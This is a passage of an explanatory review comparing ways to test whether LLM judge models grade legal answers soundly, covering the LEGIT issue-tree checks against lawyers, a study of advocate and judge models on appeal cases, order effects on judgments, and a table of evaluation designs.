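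Two groups of Korean lawyers applied these checks to answers to 44 of the problems and agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.87 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement). GPT and Gemini models reached 0.62 to 0.74 with the lawyers, but the small Gemma 3 4B reached only 0.20. When Gemini 2.0 Flash disagreed with the lawyers, it was usually too lenient, accepting legal concepts that only resembled the right one. The lenient verifiers in the medical experiments made the same kind of mistake, so a fluent answer that is close but wrong can still earn credit.

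Splitting the task into issues made the judge models agree with one another more than they did when given the whole judgment and asked for a single score from 0 to 10 for each answer. But judges that agree can share an error, so the comparison with lawyers is better evidence.

LEGIT can check an answer only for what the court discussed, so it doesn't reward good arguments the court never reached or penalize irrelevant or invented ones.

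### Does legal content or rhetorical skill persuade a judge model?

Some questions have no agreed answer to check against. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, used 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the judges had disagreed. Four models acted as advocates and wrote arguments for both sides. Judge models in 20 set-ups, including three of the four advocates, then read the facts with one argument for each side and decided who should win. Deciding who should win is a different task from choosing the better answer, but both depend on telling a strong argument from a weak one.

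The advocates argued a randomly assigned side in each case, so the merits favoured none of them on average. Each would have won half the time if argument quality had no effect. The strongest advocate in a pairing beat the weakest between 63% and 91% of the time, depending on the model deciding the case.

To find out whether legal content or presentation made the difference, Suttle and Lillis had each model argue against itself and gave only one side a summary of the arguments from the real case. GPT-4o won 56% to 68% of the time with the summary, and GPT-5.1 won 51% to 59%. The side with the summary won more often in all eight comparisons, but only one result was statistically significant on its own. Content therefore seems to matter, though the measured effect is small.

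The test may underestimate the role of substance. GPT-5.1 could probably think of most of the real arguments unaided, so the summary added little. What remains after accounting for the summary also includes some substance. Suttle and Lillis treat logical structure as one way to present a point more convincingly, but an argument that properly connects the rule to the facts is better in substance.

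They also compared jurisdictions, assuming that models know more American law than Irish law. If judges responded only to rhetoric, knowing more law shouldn't make them more responsive to the better advocate. Advocate quality mattered more in the American cases in 34 of 40 comparisons, but the difference was significant in only 13. With five cases from each jurisdiction, the difference could also be due to the particular cases.

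Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments and agreed on only 100, not far above chance. Both rated GPT-5.1 highest, as the judge models did. But the judge models consistently rated GPT-4o least persuasive, and neither graduate ranked it last. The judge models may have been responding to something the graduates didn't value, though the graduates' ratings were too inconsistent to be a firm standard for evaluating the judge models.

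Some decisions depended on the order of presentation rather than on law or rhetoric. When Suttle and Lillis swapped the order of the parties and their arguments, the winner changed in 11% of cases for Gemini 3.1 Pro and in 58% for GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning. GPT-5 nano apparently couldn't tell which argument was better, which would explain why it had looked like one of the judges least swayed by a good advocate.

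### What each design detects and misses

| Design | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic pairs with checked labels (LegalRewardBench) | Whether a judge usually picks the better answer | Reliance on length, and errors that the filter removed |
| Same content, different form (Soumik, SciStyleBench) | A preference for layout, tone or padding | Whether that preference would outweigh a legal error |
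| Same form, planted error | Whether a judge notices that error | Errors that nobody thought to plant, and errors that polish would hide |
| Issue trees (LEGIT) | Which issues an answer leaves out or gets wrong | Good points the court didn't discuss, and near misses that the judge model accepts |
| Competing advocates (Suttle and Lillis) | How much the quality of the argument changes a decision | Whether law, logic or style made the difference |

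A developer choosing a judge model for legal training would learn most by crossing the designs in the second and third rows. Each question would have four answers: sound and plain, sound and polished, unsound and plain, and unsound and polished. Lawyers would confirm that the two sound answers make the same legal points, and that the unsound ones differ from them only in the planted error and its consequences. None of these studies has done this with legal answers. The most important comparison is between the sound, plain answer and the unsound, polished one, and the judge should see that pair in both orders.
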